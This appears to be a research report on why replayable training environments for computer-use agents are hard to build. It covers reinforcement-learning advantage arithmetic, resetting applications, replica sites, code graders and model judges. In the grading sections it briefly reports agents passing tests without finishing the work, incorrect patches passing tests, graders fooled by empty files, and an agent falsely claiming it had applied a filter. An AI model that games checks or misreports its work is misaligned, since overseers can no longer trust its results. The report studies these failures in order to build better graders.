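# Replayable training environments for computer-use agents: why they are hard to build, and what this means for AI progress

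## Computer-use agents and the environments they train in

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives an image of the screen and issues clicks and keystrokes, so in principle it can use any program a person can. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples, and both also write and run code.

Developers train computer-use agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The model practises in an environment, which consists of the application or machine it acts in, the data there, and the rules by which actions change it. Developers must be able to reset this environment to exactly the same state thousands of times, which they cannot do with a live banking site or expense system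 that another company runs.

### An expense claim, screen by screen

Filing an expense claim is a typical job for a computer-use agent. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, and they list expense claims among the office tasks for which demand is growing fastest. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, traces one claim from the first screen to the last.

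The user has attended a machine-learning conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration fee, flights and hotels reimbursed. The agent's first screenshot shows the reimbursement policy open in a word processor, with browser tabs for email, a bank and the expense system. The agent replies with an action, the computer carries it out, and the agent receives a new screenshot. By step 9 the agent has scrolled to the account codes it will need for the form (10120 for conference airfare), and at step 10 it switches to the inbox. At step 102 it opens a hotel receipt that lists a nightly rate, a service fee, taxes and a total of $2,353.99. Only the total belongs in the claim. The employee number is in neither the instruction nor the emails, so at step 139 the agent opens an old claim to find it. It checks the charges against the bank at step 249, starts the form around step 290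 and submits it at step 492.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, an earlier research environment, set this loop out formally. At step k the computer is in some state sₖ, which includes every file, record and open window. The agent sees only an observation of it, usually the screenshot, and returns an action aₖ such as "click at (300, 540)". The software then determines the next state:

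sₖ₊₁ = T(sₖ, aₖ)

T, the transition function, is whatever the software does in response to the click. The loop repeats until the agent declares the task done or infeasible, or runs out of steps. Most of the state is off screen at any moment, so the agent spends much of the expense claim task looking things up.

### What a task consists of

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of training tasks for computer-use agents, defines a task as a triple (t, s, r) of an instruction, a starting state and a grader.

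The instruction t for the expense claim is a paragraph in the user's voice. It names the trip and the costs, points to the inbox and the bank account, and tells the agent to follow the policy.

The starting state s is much larger. It includes the emails with their receipts, the bank transactions, the old claim with the employee number, the files on the desktop and the windows already open. These have to agree, because a bank charge that differs from its receipt by a few dollars would change the task. The email, bank and expense sites are replicas, purpose-built imitations that the developer fully controls. A setup program writes the required records into each site before the attempt begins.

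The grader r turns the state at the end of the attempt into a score between 0 and 1. *CoArena* (2026) sketches a grader for a much simpler claim, in which the agent fills in a form from a spreadsheet of receipts and downloads a summary. The grader is a program that compares the summary's totals and number of rows with the spreadsheet. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the grader reads the final records and uploaded files and awards partial credit against a list of checkpoints, averaging about 27 per task. The run described above scored 0.76. The agent had submitted the claim, but with small errors in the location for the daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments.

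A single spreadsheet replica might support hundreds of tasks, according to Barber and Denain, whereas a coding environment often supports just one.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Developers call the training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because an automatic check supplies the score. The agent makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same task from the same starting state. It receives only a score for each rollout, not a demonstration of the right clicks.

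A score means little by itself, since 0.5 may be excellent on a hard claim and poor on an easy one. Older methods dealt with this by training a second model, often about as large as the agent's own, to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, replaced that model with the average score of the group, which takes much less compute. Each rollout i receives an "advantage"

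Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where rᵢ is its score and the mean and standard deviation cover all the rollouts in the group. A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less so. Wang and colleagues use the same formula for computer-use agents.

Take eight rollouts of the expense claim and a strict grader that gives 1 for a correct claim and 0 for anything else. Two succeed, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The successes lie 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The squared distances add up to 2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625 = 1.5. Dividing by 8 gives 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (This follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) in dividing by the group size. Dividing by 7 instead would give +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR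 Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention.)

The same arithmetic for other results:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
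| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occurred |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. When all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula then becomes 0/0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The developer has paid for eight attempts from which the model learns nothing. *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both passes and failures.

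That takes a lot of compute when successes are rare. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 43% of groups. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. That comes to about 10 attempts at a 10% success rate and about 100 at 1%, and each attempt by a computer-use agent can take hundreds of steps. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* suggests focusing on tasks the agent currently completes about 30–70% of the time. Partial credit also helps, because eight incomplete claims can still get different scores.

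The signal also doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones within a rollout, because the basic version of the method gives every action the same advantage. If an agent reads the policy correctly, finds every receipt and then types one wrong total, all of its several hundred actions are marked down. Amazon AGI Lab warns that this can suppress useful habits along with the mistake. The remedy is more comparisons or finer scores, both of which require the comparisons to be fair.

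### Why the environment must be replayable

Suppose that four of the eight rollouts start with a hotel receipt missing from the inbox. The agent works equally well in all eight. The four with the receipt score 1 and the four without it score 0, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. If three of the four successful rollouts opened the bank tab before the inbox, training will make that habit more likely, though it did not affect the result.

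A simple model shows what has gone wrong. Let each score be the sum of how well the agent acted, qᵢ, and how favourable its starting state was, dᵢ. (Real scores don't add up so neatly, but the point survives.) Then

rᵢ − mean(r) = (qᵢ − mean(q)) + (dᵢ − mean(d))

When the starting states are identical, the second bracket is zero, so subtracting the group average removes the difficulty of the task and leaves only the effect of what the agent did. Otherwise the second bracket remains, and the comparison mixes the agent's skill with the luck of its starting state.

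The effects of pure luck mostly average out over enough groups, since the missing receipt will affect other rollouts next time, but the developer needs extra attempts. Leftovers from earlier attempts are worse because their effects are systematic. If one rollout submits the claim and nobody clears it, the next begins in an expense system that already contains it. The agent may then run into a duplicate warning, or earn full marks from a poorly designed grader without doing anything. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about simultaneous attempts in *CUA-Sandbox*, a system for running many environments side by side. Each attempt changes files, sessions or databases, so each needs its own copy of whatever can change.

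An environment is replayable if the developer can restore it to the same starting state any number of times and the same actions then have the same effects. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a test suite built on ten purpose-made websites, meets this definition because a fixed random seed generates all the data for a task, and the same action in the same state always produces the same next state. In *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates simulated businesses for training, the same seed and sequence of actions reproduce the entire run.

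Real software is harder to make repeatable, because pages load at varying speeds and background jobs finish in varying order. Yan and colleagues therefore check for sameness only in the observations that bear on the task, the records the grader reads and the final result. That looser standard is probably the sensible one for real applications. The agent's actions, however, should vary between attempts. The agent picks them partly at random, and without that randomness, eight rollouts in a perfectly repeatable environment would be identical, leaving no differences to learn from.

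Live websites don't meet the definition of a replayable training environment. Wang and colleagues cite logins, rate limits and records that an outsider can't restore. Amazon AGI Lab also warns that a half-trained agent using live sites might delete data or buy something for $5,000.

Replaying an environment also differs from replaying a recorded session, which holds only the screenshots and clicks of one person doing the job once. If the agent opens a tab that the person never opened, the recording contains no screenshot of what comes next. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier test sets for confining agents to pages saved in advance. Xie and colleagues point out that scoring an agent by how well it matches a recording also assumes a single right way to do the task, and so penalises correct alternatives, such as checking the bank before the receipts. Models can still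 learn by imitating recordings, and developers do train them this way, but a recording can't be used to score an attempt that nobody has made before.

Evaluation needs the same property as training. Two models tested on different inboxes, or on a live site six months apart, have not taken the same test. *OSWorld 2.0* freezes the tasks, website code and machine images for each release, and allows comparisons only within a release. The same environment can therefore be used for both training and evaluation, though training dominates the market. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber those for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

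### The early research environments

*WebArena*, from July 2023, is a set of working websites that researchers host on their own machines: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, with data copied from real sites. It comes with 812 tasks and with scripts that reset the sites to a fixed starting state.

*OSWorld*, from April 2024, extended the idea from websites to the whole desktop. It runs real operating systems and applications inside virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. Each of its 369 main tasks has a setup procedure and a grading script, and researchers can restore the machine from a saved snapshot between attempts.

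People wrote those tasks and graders by hand, and training requires far more of them. Wang and colleagues say that writing a single task by hand takes hours of expert effort, and they call the resulting shortage "structural rather than algorithmic". Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck for AI capabilities in general, and Amazon AGI Lab calls data, in which it includes environments and graders, a major bottleneck for computer use. These sources know the work well, but some have a stake in the claim, since Wang and colleagues were introducing a remedy for the shortage and many of Barber and Denain's interviewees sell environments. The failures that *OSWorld 2.0* records may also have causes other than a lack of training environments. Its agents mostly manage the clicking, but they lose track of constraints, miss messages that arrive partway through a task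 and skip the final check. More practice may or may not fix those faults. It is therefore unclear whether the supply of replayable environments limits how fast computer-use agents improve.

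## Restoring an application to the same starting point

### The coding baseline

A coding task starts from a specific commit, which is a recorded version of all the files in a software project's repository. The developer packages those files in a container with the libraries and tools the code needs to run. To reset the task, the developer deletes the used container and starts a new one from the same stored image. Nearly everything that can affect the result is a file in that image, so the new container reproduces the starting point almost completely.

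Some coding tasks are exceptions. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a training method that copies a coding environment partway through an attempt, runs each task's tests three times before accepting the task. In SWE-Gym, a public collection of coding tasks, 166 of 2,438 tasks (6.8%) failed this check. The method also keeps a frozen copy of the public package library, so that an install command always fetches the same files. For the few tests that contact the internet, it replays stored responses.

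Agents can now build many of these containers themselves. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 54 repositories in seven programming languages, 21 of them research projects and the rest popular open-source programs. One agent reads the repository, another plans the setup, and a third writes a Dockerfile, the script that builds the container. The system runs the script, summarises any errors and tries again. Across four language models, it produced working containers for an average of 43.5 repositories, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code running the same models. Its best result was 49 out of 54 (91%) with Claude Opus 4, while Claude Code managed 25 with that model.

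Much of the gap probably comes from how long each agent kept working, since Claude Code's attempts with Opus 4 lasted 84 seconds on average and EnvAgent's lasted 43 minutes. The figures also probably understate what agents could do by late 2026, because the models are old and Cheng and colleagues avoided the strongest ones to isolate the effect of their workflow.

A container can start even though it is set up incorrectly. If an optional library is missing, some tests may be skipped without warning, and a grader that relies on them will miss errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore wrote 2,108 checks by hand, and the working containers from the best run scored about 82% on them. The study covers only software that fits in one container. An expense system often doesn't, because it may need a web server, a database and a mail service with consistent records.

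### What an application adds

Restoring an application's code doesn't restore its records. These are usually stored in a database on a server, often on a different machine from the one the agent uses, so resetting the agent's desktop doesn't remove a claim it has submitted. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a system for training agents on phones, only returns to the home screen between most attempts because a full reset takes several minutes. Files or copied text can therefore carry over into the next attempt. Even a full reset of the phone doesn't remove a post the agent has made on a social network.

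Logins are also part of the server's state. The server sets how long a session lasts, so a saved browser that opened to the user's inbox last week may open to a login form today.

Clocks cause problems more gradually. A starting state saved in June contains June's dates, but a restored machine normally takes the present date from its host. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025), an account of repairs to the OSWorld tasks, describes reservation tasks that became invalid as time passed. The date can also change the records themselves. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a banking replica, built for a benchmark covering six platforms, in which the current date determines whether a transfer counts as completed or merely scheduled. Without a fixed date, two rollouts on different days could start with different account records.

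Anything the task loads from the network can change or become unavailable too. Speedtest.net removed an export button that one OSWorld task depended on. XLANG Lab kept its setup files on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads whenever the number of downloads got too high.

Background processes affect the starting point mostly through timing. In one OSWorld task, the user wants an image pasted at the cursor, and the setup program presses the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If the word processor hasn't finished loading, the key presses are lost and the agent starts from a different place. LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time on freshly restored cloud machines, so this is a realistic risk. Programs left over from an earlier attempt can also interfere, so Shen and colleagues' setup procedure clears them first.

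The screen also has to match. If a window opens 200 pixels further left, a click at the same coordinates has a different effect. A notification or dialog can take the keyboard focus, so the agent's typing goes to the wrong program. One hotel-booking task in *OSWorld 2.0* includes a promotional pop-up that appears at a random position and keeps moving after each screenshot, so the agent misses when it clicks where it saw the close button.

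Licences restrict which software a developer can copy. Shen and colleagues' Windows tasks require users to activate Windows themselves, and the macOS and iOS tasks need Apple hardware. For *Gym-Anything*, a system that turns existing software into environments, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) catalogued about 16,600 applications that people use at work in the United States. Only about 3,400, roughly one in five, passed their filter, which required an application to be free, have a graphical interface, and need neither an online account nor special hardware that a computer can't simulate. They replaced the rest with the closest usable programs of the same kind. Even where a licence permits copying, each copy may need its own activation, and a lapsed activation changes the starting state.

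Disturbances that are rare at any one step become likely over a long task. Suppose, as an invented example, that each step has an independent 1% chance of a change the developer didn't control. The share of rollouts that get through n steps without such a change is then 0.99ⁿ. That is 37% for 100 steps and 4% for 318 steps, the average number of tool calls Claude Opus 4.7 made per task in *OSWorld 2.0*. In a group of eight 100-step rollouts, all eight would be unaffected only about three times in 10,000. To keep 95% of the 318-step rollouts unaffected, the developer would have to reduce the rate to about one change in 6,200 steps. Real disturbances tend to cluster and many are harmless, so the calculation is a better guide to how the risk grows with length than to how often real runs go wrong.

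### Why live sites make a poor base

A live site has most of these problems at once, and its operator introduces some of them on purpose. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists personalisation, limits on requests per visitor, anti-bot measures, and A/B tests, which show visitors different versions of a page to see which works better. Two rollouts that start in the same minute may therefore get different pages.

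Group training makes the blocking worse. Dozens of simultaneous visits from one network address look like an attack, so the site may let some rollouts through and stop others with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The differences in score then depend partly on which rollouts the site blocked. The developer also can't unsend the agent's messages, or make a real shop run out of stock to see how the agent copes.

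Some OSWorld tasks used real websites, and the benchmark's history is good evidence of the upkeep this requires. The team spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release in April 2024. Fifteen months later, about ten people spent roughly two months working on some 300 reported problems. Many were ambiguous instructions or faulty graders, which a frozen website would not have fixed. But the problems also included shopping sites that rejected the agent as a robot, blocked network addresses, and a car-rental site that added CAPTCHAs after the task was written. XLANG Lab routed some traffic through proxies, replaced the most heavily protected sites with similar ones, and started building simulated pages. For *OSWorld 2.0*, the lab hosted 31 websites itself and left the open web available only for searching and browsing.

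(Some researchers have trained agents on live sites all the same.)

### Virtual-machine snapshots

The most direct remedy is to restore a saved snapshot of the whole virtual machine, as OSWorld does. *AgentHijack* (2026), a robustness test built on OSWorld, describes three setup phases. The machine starts from its snapshot, the setup program copies in and opens the files for the task, and the program then runs any remaining commands, such as opening a particular page in the browser.

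*OS-Omni* follows much the same order, but the reset mechanism differs by platform. Linux reverts to a snapshot, Windows restores a master copy of its virtual disk, macOS and the iOS simulator start from clones, and Android uses commands to reset the apps and the device. A developer who wants to cover all of them has to maintain several reset systems.

Snapshots lose little realism, since the agent uses real applications on a real operating system, but they give developers less control. A snapshot covers only one machine, so it can't restore a server elsewhere. Aggarwal and colleagues also point out that developers can't inspect a snapshot, track its versions or reuse part of it for another task, and that changing anything means repeating the manual setup.

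Developers can also take snapshots in the middle of an attempt. *OS-Wizard* (2026), which explores specialised software to collect training data, saves the machine's state at important points. To return to a particular state, it loads the last snapshot taken before that state and repeats only the actions between the two. Even a full machine snapshot didn't reliably restore the state of one virtual graphics device, so the system had to use a different kind of virtual display.

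*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) does something similar with containers. Partway through a rollout, it saves the changed files and the memory of the running programs, including the browser, and then starts several rollouts from that point. Because these branches share everything up to that point, they help separate good actions from bad ones within a rollout. Restoring closes the old network connections, so each branch has to open new ones. The method compares screenshots and grading results before and after restoring, but these checks don't guarantee that two branches will behave identically if background events or outside services are involved.

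### Staged setup scripts

A developer can also store the instructions for reaching the starting state. Aggarwal and colleagues divide these instructions into three scripts. The first installs the software, which for an expense system might include a server and database. The second configures it with realistic data and settings, such as the employees and the reimbursement policy. The third prepares one task, for example by adding one traveller's receipts. The system saves the result of each stage, so a hundred tasks in the same application can share the results of the first two scripts and run only their own third script.

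Scripts are plain text, which people and coding agents can read, compare and edit. They can set up software as real as a snapshot's, provided the developer can host it. However, a script only lists the steps for reaching a state, and the same steps can produce a different state later. For example, if a script installs the newest version of a package, the buttons may move. Installing from a frozen package library prevents this. To handle slow-loading programs, XLANG Lab changed its commands for opening files so that the setup waits for each one to finish.

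The two techniques work well together, since the saved result of a stage serves as a snapshot whose origin the developer can read.

### Replicas with fixed data and a fixed clock

Neither technique helps with Gmail or Airbnb, whose servers belong to someone else, so the developer has to build a replica. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides replicas of 11 well-known consumer sites, including Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail and United Airlines. The prices, availability, messages, date and time zone are fixed. The agent starts logged in and never has to solve a CAPTCHA. Each replica keeps its state in the browser's local storage, which survives page reloads, and opening a special page on the site resets everything to the default.

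If the replica has a server, the developer must also keep simultaneous rollouts separate. The websites in *OSWorld 2.0* do this by tying each set of records to an identifier in the browser's cookie, so several agents can use one copy of the banking site without seeing each other's transactions. The starting records are a structured text file, and a reset can delete the agent's uploads along with the records. CUA-Gym's replicas have a comparable interface. The *OSWorld 2.0* sites also have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up on the real site.

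Shen and colleagues built 18 applications of this kind, and 180 of their 300 tasks use at least one. Their banking application always treats 1 June 2026 as today. The setup program restores the standard data, adds the records for the task, opens the application and checks the starting state before the agent takes over. This check takes little work and keeps a faulty starting state from being mistaken for a failure by the agent.

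Replicas offer the most control. In Garg and colleagues' version of Uber, a developer can slow down the search for a driver, make a booking fail or change the price formula, none of which is possible on the real site. But replicas are less realistic. An agent that always starts logged in gets no practice at logging in, and no other customer takes the last hotel room unless a developer programs that to happen. The agent can also use only the functions that the developer chose to copy.

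Developers can put some of the missing disorder back in a controlled way. *OSWorld 2.0* sends new emails and chat messages during certain tasks. *ENVS* (2026) adds a simulated second user to the OSWorld desktop, who opens other programs and interrupts the agent while it works. It has 153 kinds of disturbance, with 24 reserved for testing. The simulated user may not type or click in windows it didn't open, or touch any file the grader reads, and the agent must be able to recover within a few actions. Controlled disturbances seem a better source of variety than leftovers from earlier attempts, though *Darwin Mobile Agent* defends those leftovers as useful preparation for real phones. A developer who chooses the disturbance can give the same one to every rollout in a group, which keeps the comparison fair.

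### Capturing and replaying real pages

Building replicas one at a time limits how many sites an agent can practise on. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, a project at Apple, copy what real sites send to the browser instead. When a browser opens a page, it sends the server a series of requests and receives a reply to each. The method stores these replies and later serves them from a local machine:

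1. An agent carries out a task on the live site while a recorder stores every request and reply.
2. The system plays the session back, looking up each new request in the store. Some lookups fail because requests contain parts that change at every visit, such as the time or a session code. A request for London hotels at 10:01 doesn't match the stored request from 10:00.
3. The system pairs each failed request with the most similar stored one, works out which parts changed, and writes rules for that site to ignore them. It also makes up replies to requests that don't affect the task, such as those that collect visitor statistics.
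4. It tests the result with the network cut off, and keeps the session only if the agent can complete the task from the stored replies.

The tasks came from a collection covering 146,000 websites, and about 15,600 captured environments survived the process.

A captured site can do more than the recorded session of screenshots and clicks ruled out in the previous section, because the site's own code still runs in the browser. Menus open and pages respond even if the agent acts in a new order. But the server's reply is available only if the same request was made during recording. An agent that searches for Lisbon when the recording covers only London gets no proper answer. A captured site also has no working database, so it is a poor fit for tasks like an expense claim, where the agent must change records and find them changed later. Kar and colleagues describe captured sites as narrow, static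 views of the originals.

Weblica therefore had a coding agent write a second set of websites from scratch, partly to cover tasks that change stored data, and trained the same model on each set separately. On a test of varied live websites, the model trained on the generated sites succeeded 39.2% of the time, against 35.3% for the one trained on the captured sites. On a shopping test, training on the captured sites gave a slightly higher score, 35.8% to 34.2%, but that difference is within the variation between repeated runs. Capture preserves the look of real sites but gave no clear advantage in training. *MintAct* (2026), a later agent that uses both of Weblica's collections, drew its 10,000 web tasks for reinforcement learning from the generated sites.

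## Checking whether the agent did the task

Identical starting states make attempts comparable, but the developer still needs a grader to score them. For coding tasks, a grader often already exists, because programmers in well-run projects usually write tests when they fix a bug or add a feature. The developer can give the agent the project as it was before the change, ask it to make the same change, and run the programmers' tests on the result.

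An agent can pass a task's tests without finishing the job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this in August 2025 using 18 issues (requests for a fix or a feature) from two large open-source projects. Each had taken a human maintainer between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which couldn't see the tests, passed them in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that the project couldn't have accepted any of them without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of these four, about a third of the average time for the original work.

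The study is small and used an old model, and both projects have unusually high standards. A newer agent might well write the missing documentation, but a grader that only runs the tests doesn't reward that.

Tests can also pass incorrect code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker making repeated attempts found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. Even so, the developer of a coding task starts with a grader for the main behaviour, which the developer of an office task usually lacks.

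### The checks for one task

Makers of calendar software test whether the software works, for instance whether dragging an event changes its time. Their tests can't show whether a particular user's meeting has moved to the right day, or whether the right people know about it. Someone has to write those checks for each task.

Take the instruction "Move Thursday's meeting to Friday at 10:00 and tell the attendees". Replicas of a calendar and a mail service, like those that Garg and colleagues built, could host it. Suppose the starting state contains one Thursday meeting, which lasts 45 minutes and has three attendees, along with some unrelated events and emails. A grader could save all the records before and after the attempt and check that:

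1. the meeting starts at 10:00 on Friday and still lasts 45 minutes;
2. no copy of it remains on Thursday;
3. it has the same three attendees;
4. each attendee has received a message, sent during the attempt, that gives the new time;
5. nobody else has received a message;
6. every other event, email, contact and setting is as it was at the start.

Even this small task has many correct end states. The agent might drag the event to Friday, or delete it and create a new one, so the first check can't rely on the event's internal identifier. It might send one email, three emails or the calendar's own update notice. The message might say "10 on Friday" or "tomorrow at ten", and a search for the text "10:00" would reject both.

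The results are also spread over several programs. The first three checks read the calendar's records, and the next two read the mail server's. If the agent may use a chat program instead of email, the grader has to check that program's records too.

The sixth check is for unwanted side effects. The developer can't list every possible accident in advance, but can list the records that the task may change. The attempt fails if any other record differs between the start and the end. For example, deleting a dentist's appointment during an unrelated task fails the attempt, even if the developer never anticipated that mistake. The list must include harmless changes, such as an email that the mail program marks as read when the agent opens it. The check also needs a controlled environment, because on a live system the comparison would include other people's changes.

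### Code that inspects the final state

A program like this reads the records directly, so it detects changes that never appeared on screen, and it returns the same result every time. Garg and colleagues' graders similarly compare the changes an attempt made to the browser's stored data with a list of required values. If the task also includes a question, a model checks the agent's answer, and both checks must pass.

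Such programs often reject correct work that their writers didn't foresee. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the benchmarks' own code graders with expert labels on 1,302 attempts by web agents. When the code passed an attempt, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the code passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. One grader required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

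The repair of OSWorld gives an idea of how much work better graders take. About ten people spent two months on the 300 reported problems. If they worked full time, that is about 20 person-months, or more than a working day for each of the 369 tasks. XLANG Lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 and concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

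Many of the faults were in the instructions and graders. One task required double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and its grader had to be changed to accept either spacing for the empty line between them. Another task was to join two data files, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the second header row. Some graders marked equivalent spreadsheet formulas as wrong. Some tasks were considered impossible until an agent found a way to do them, for example by installing an extension to change an editor's background.

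XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders rather than the tasks, so that scores would stay comparable. It added alternative correct answers, allowed small differences in colour, and ignored formatting that didn't affect the content, such as a dollar sign in a currency field. For some documents, it replaced pass-or-fail grading with a score between 0 and 1.

The repaired grading scripts still reject some correct work. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people review Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 of the tasks. The scripts had passed about 202 of the attempts (55.9%). The study's accuracy figures imply that the reviewers accepted about 35 more, which would put the true success rate near 66%.

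Models can now write grading code, though not always well. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, asked four graduate students to check a small sample of model-written graders, and the students considered 76% of them correct. Most of the errors came from faulty resets. The reset filled the site's database with different random data, so the grader was looking for records that no longer existed. In building CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues had to block graders that awarded points because a file existed, which an empty file would satisfy. (They also keep the agent that writes the grader separate from the one that sets up the task.)

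### A model that judges screenshots

The alternative is to show a model the instruction and a record of the attempt and ask it whether the agent succeeded. This doesn't require writing code for each task, and it works on live sites whose internal records the developer can't read.

The judge needs more than the last screenshot, which in the meeting task might show the sent email but not the calendar. But showing it every screenshot from a long attempt makes the important ones easy to miss. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with WebJudge, in which a model first lists the key requirements of the task. It then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Finally, it gives a verdict based on the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions.

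Screenshots still leave out much of the state. If the agent accidentally deleted a calendar event in a week it never displayed again, no later image would show the deletion. Judges also miss things that are visible. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the basket, and the judge reported a purchase. In another case, the agent wrongly stated that it had applied a search filter, and the judge accepted the claim. Judges had even more trouble with side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

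Cui and colleagues let the judge examine the computer itself. The judge starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the actions, and looks up earlier screenshots if those aren't enough. If it still can't tell whether the task was done, it runs commands, opens files or clicks through the application. The judge can therefore check much of what code can check, without a new program for each task. But the developer has to keep the machine in its final state until the judge has finished, and the judge must avoid changing the evidence.

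### Rubrics with partial credit

A rubric divides the task into criteria and gives each a number of points. Code, a model or a mixture of the two can then score them. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a model-based system of this kind from Microsoft and the browser company Browserbase, called the Universal Verifier. Its rubric score is

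score = points earned / points available

over the criteria that apply. ("Buy non-organic blueberries" doesn't apply if the organic ones were in stock.)

The system writes the rubric before it sees the attempt, because a model that writes the rubric while looking at the attempt tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. It then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. In a further pass, it checks for actions the user didn't request, such as buying a warranty along with the product. It gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page can earn full points on the rubric and still fail on the outcome.

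Partial credit helps when no attempt fully succeeds, but the points must be assigned carefully. In the meeting task, the third, fifth and sixth checks pass at the start, so an agent that does nothing scores 0.5 if all checks are worth the same. A better rubric would award points only for the move and the messages, and deduct points for unwanted changes. Rosset and colleagues also warn against criteria that depend on one another, because one early mistake then loses points on several of them. They attribute roughly half of their system's improvement during development to better rubrics.

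An agent can also get a high partial score on a task it failed. If it tells only two of the three attendees, it may deserve most of the points in training, but the third person will still come on Thursday. Epoch AI therefore charts results on *OSWorld 2.0* by the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and keeps the partial scores separately.

### How often model judges agree with people

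Two more studies compared judges' verdicts with human labels. *StructAgent* (2026) checked a judge modelled on WebJudge before using it to score a web agent. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods on phone tasks, each with five models.

| Study | Attempts | Judge | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Live websites | WebJudge | About 85% |
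| *StructAgent* | 150, web | WebJudge-style | 86% |
| Rosset and colleagues | 106, web | WebJudge | 64% |
| Rosset and colleagues | The same 106 | Universal Verifier | 88% |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | 931, phone | 30 combinations | 76–91% |
| Cui and colleagues | 361, desktop | Best using only the recorded attempt | 85% |
| Cui and colleagues | The same 361 | Judge that can examine the machine | 93% |

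Lù and colleagues report precision instead, which is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded. None of their 12 judges exceeded 70%.

Two human annotators gave the same verdict 89.3% of the time in Lù and colleagues' study and 88.4% in the phone study, so the best automated judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Standards also differ between studies. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had called successful and considered eight of them failures. Differing standards may partly explain why WebJudge scored 85% in one study and 64% in another, though the attempts also came from different agents.

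Whether a judge passes failures or rejects successes matters as much as how often it errs. On the 106 web attempts, WebJudge passed 40% of the failures, and the Universal Verifier passed 8%. On a second set of 140 attempts, the figures were 22% and 1%. However, the Universal Verifier also rejected nearly a third of the true successes in each set. Using a stronger model in the older judges also reduced false passes, but usually increased false fails. The judges in all these studies ran on models released between 2024 and early 2026, and judges using newer models may do better.

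### What a few false passes do to the rewards

Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the grader passes every success but also 2% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, the grader passes all 50 successes and 19 of the 950 failures. It is right on 98.1% of all attempts, but 19 of the 69 attempts it rewards, or 28%, are failures.

In general, with a true success rate p, a false-pass rate f and a false-fail rate m,

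wrong share of rewards = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − m)]

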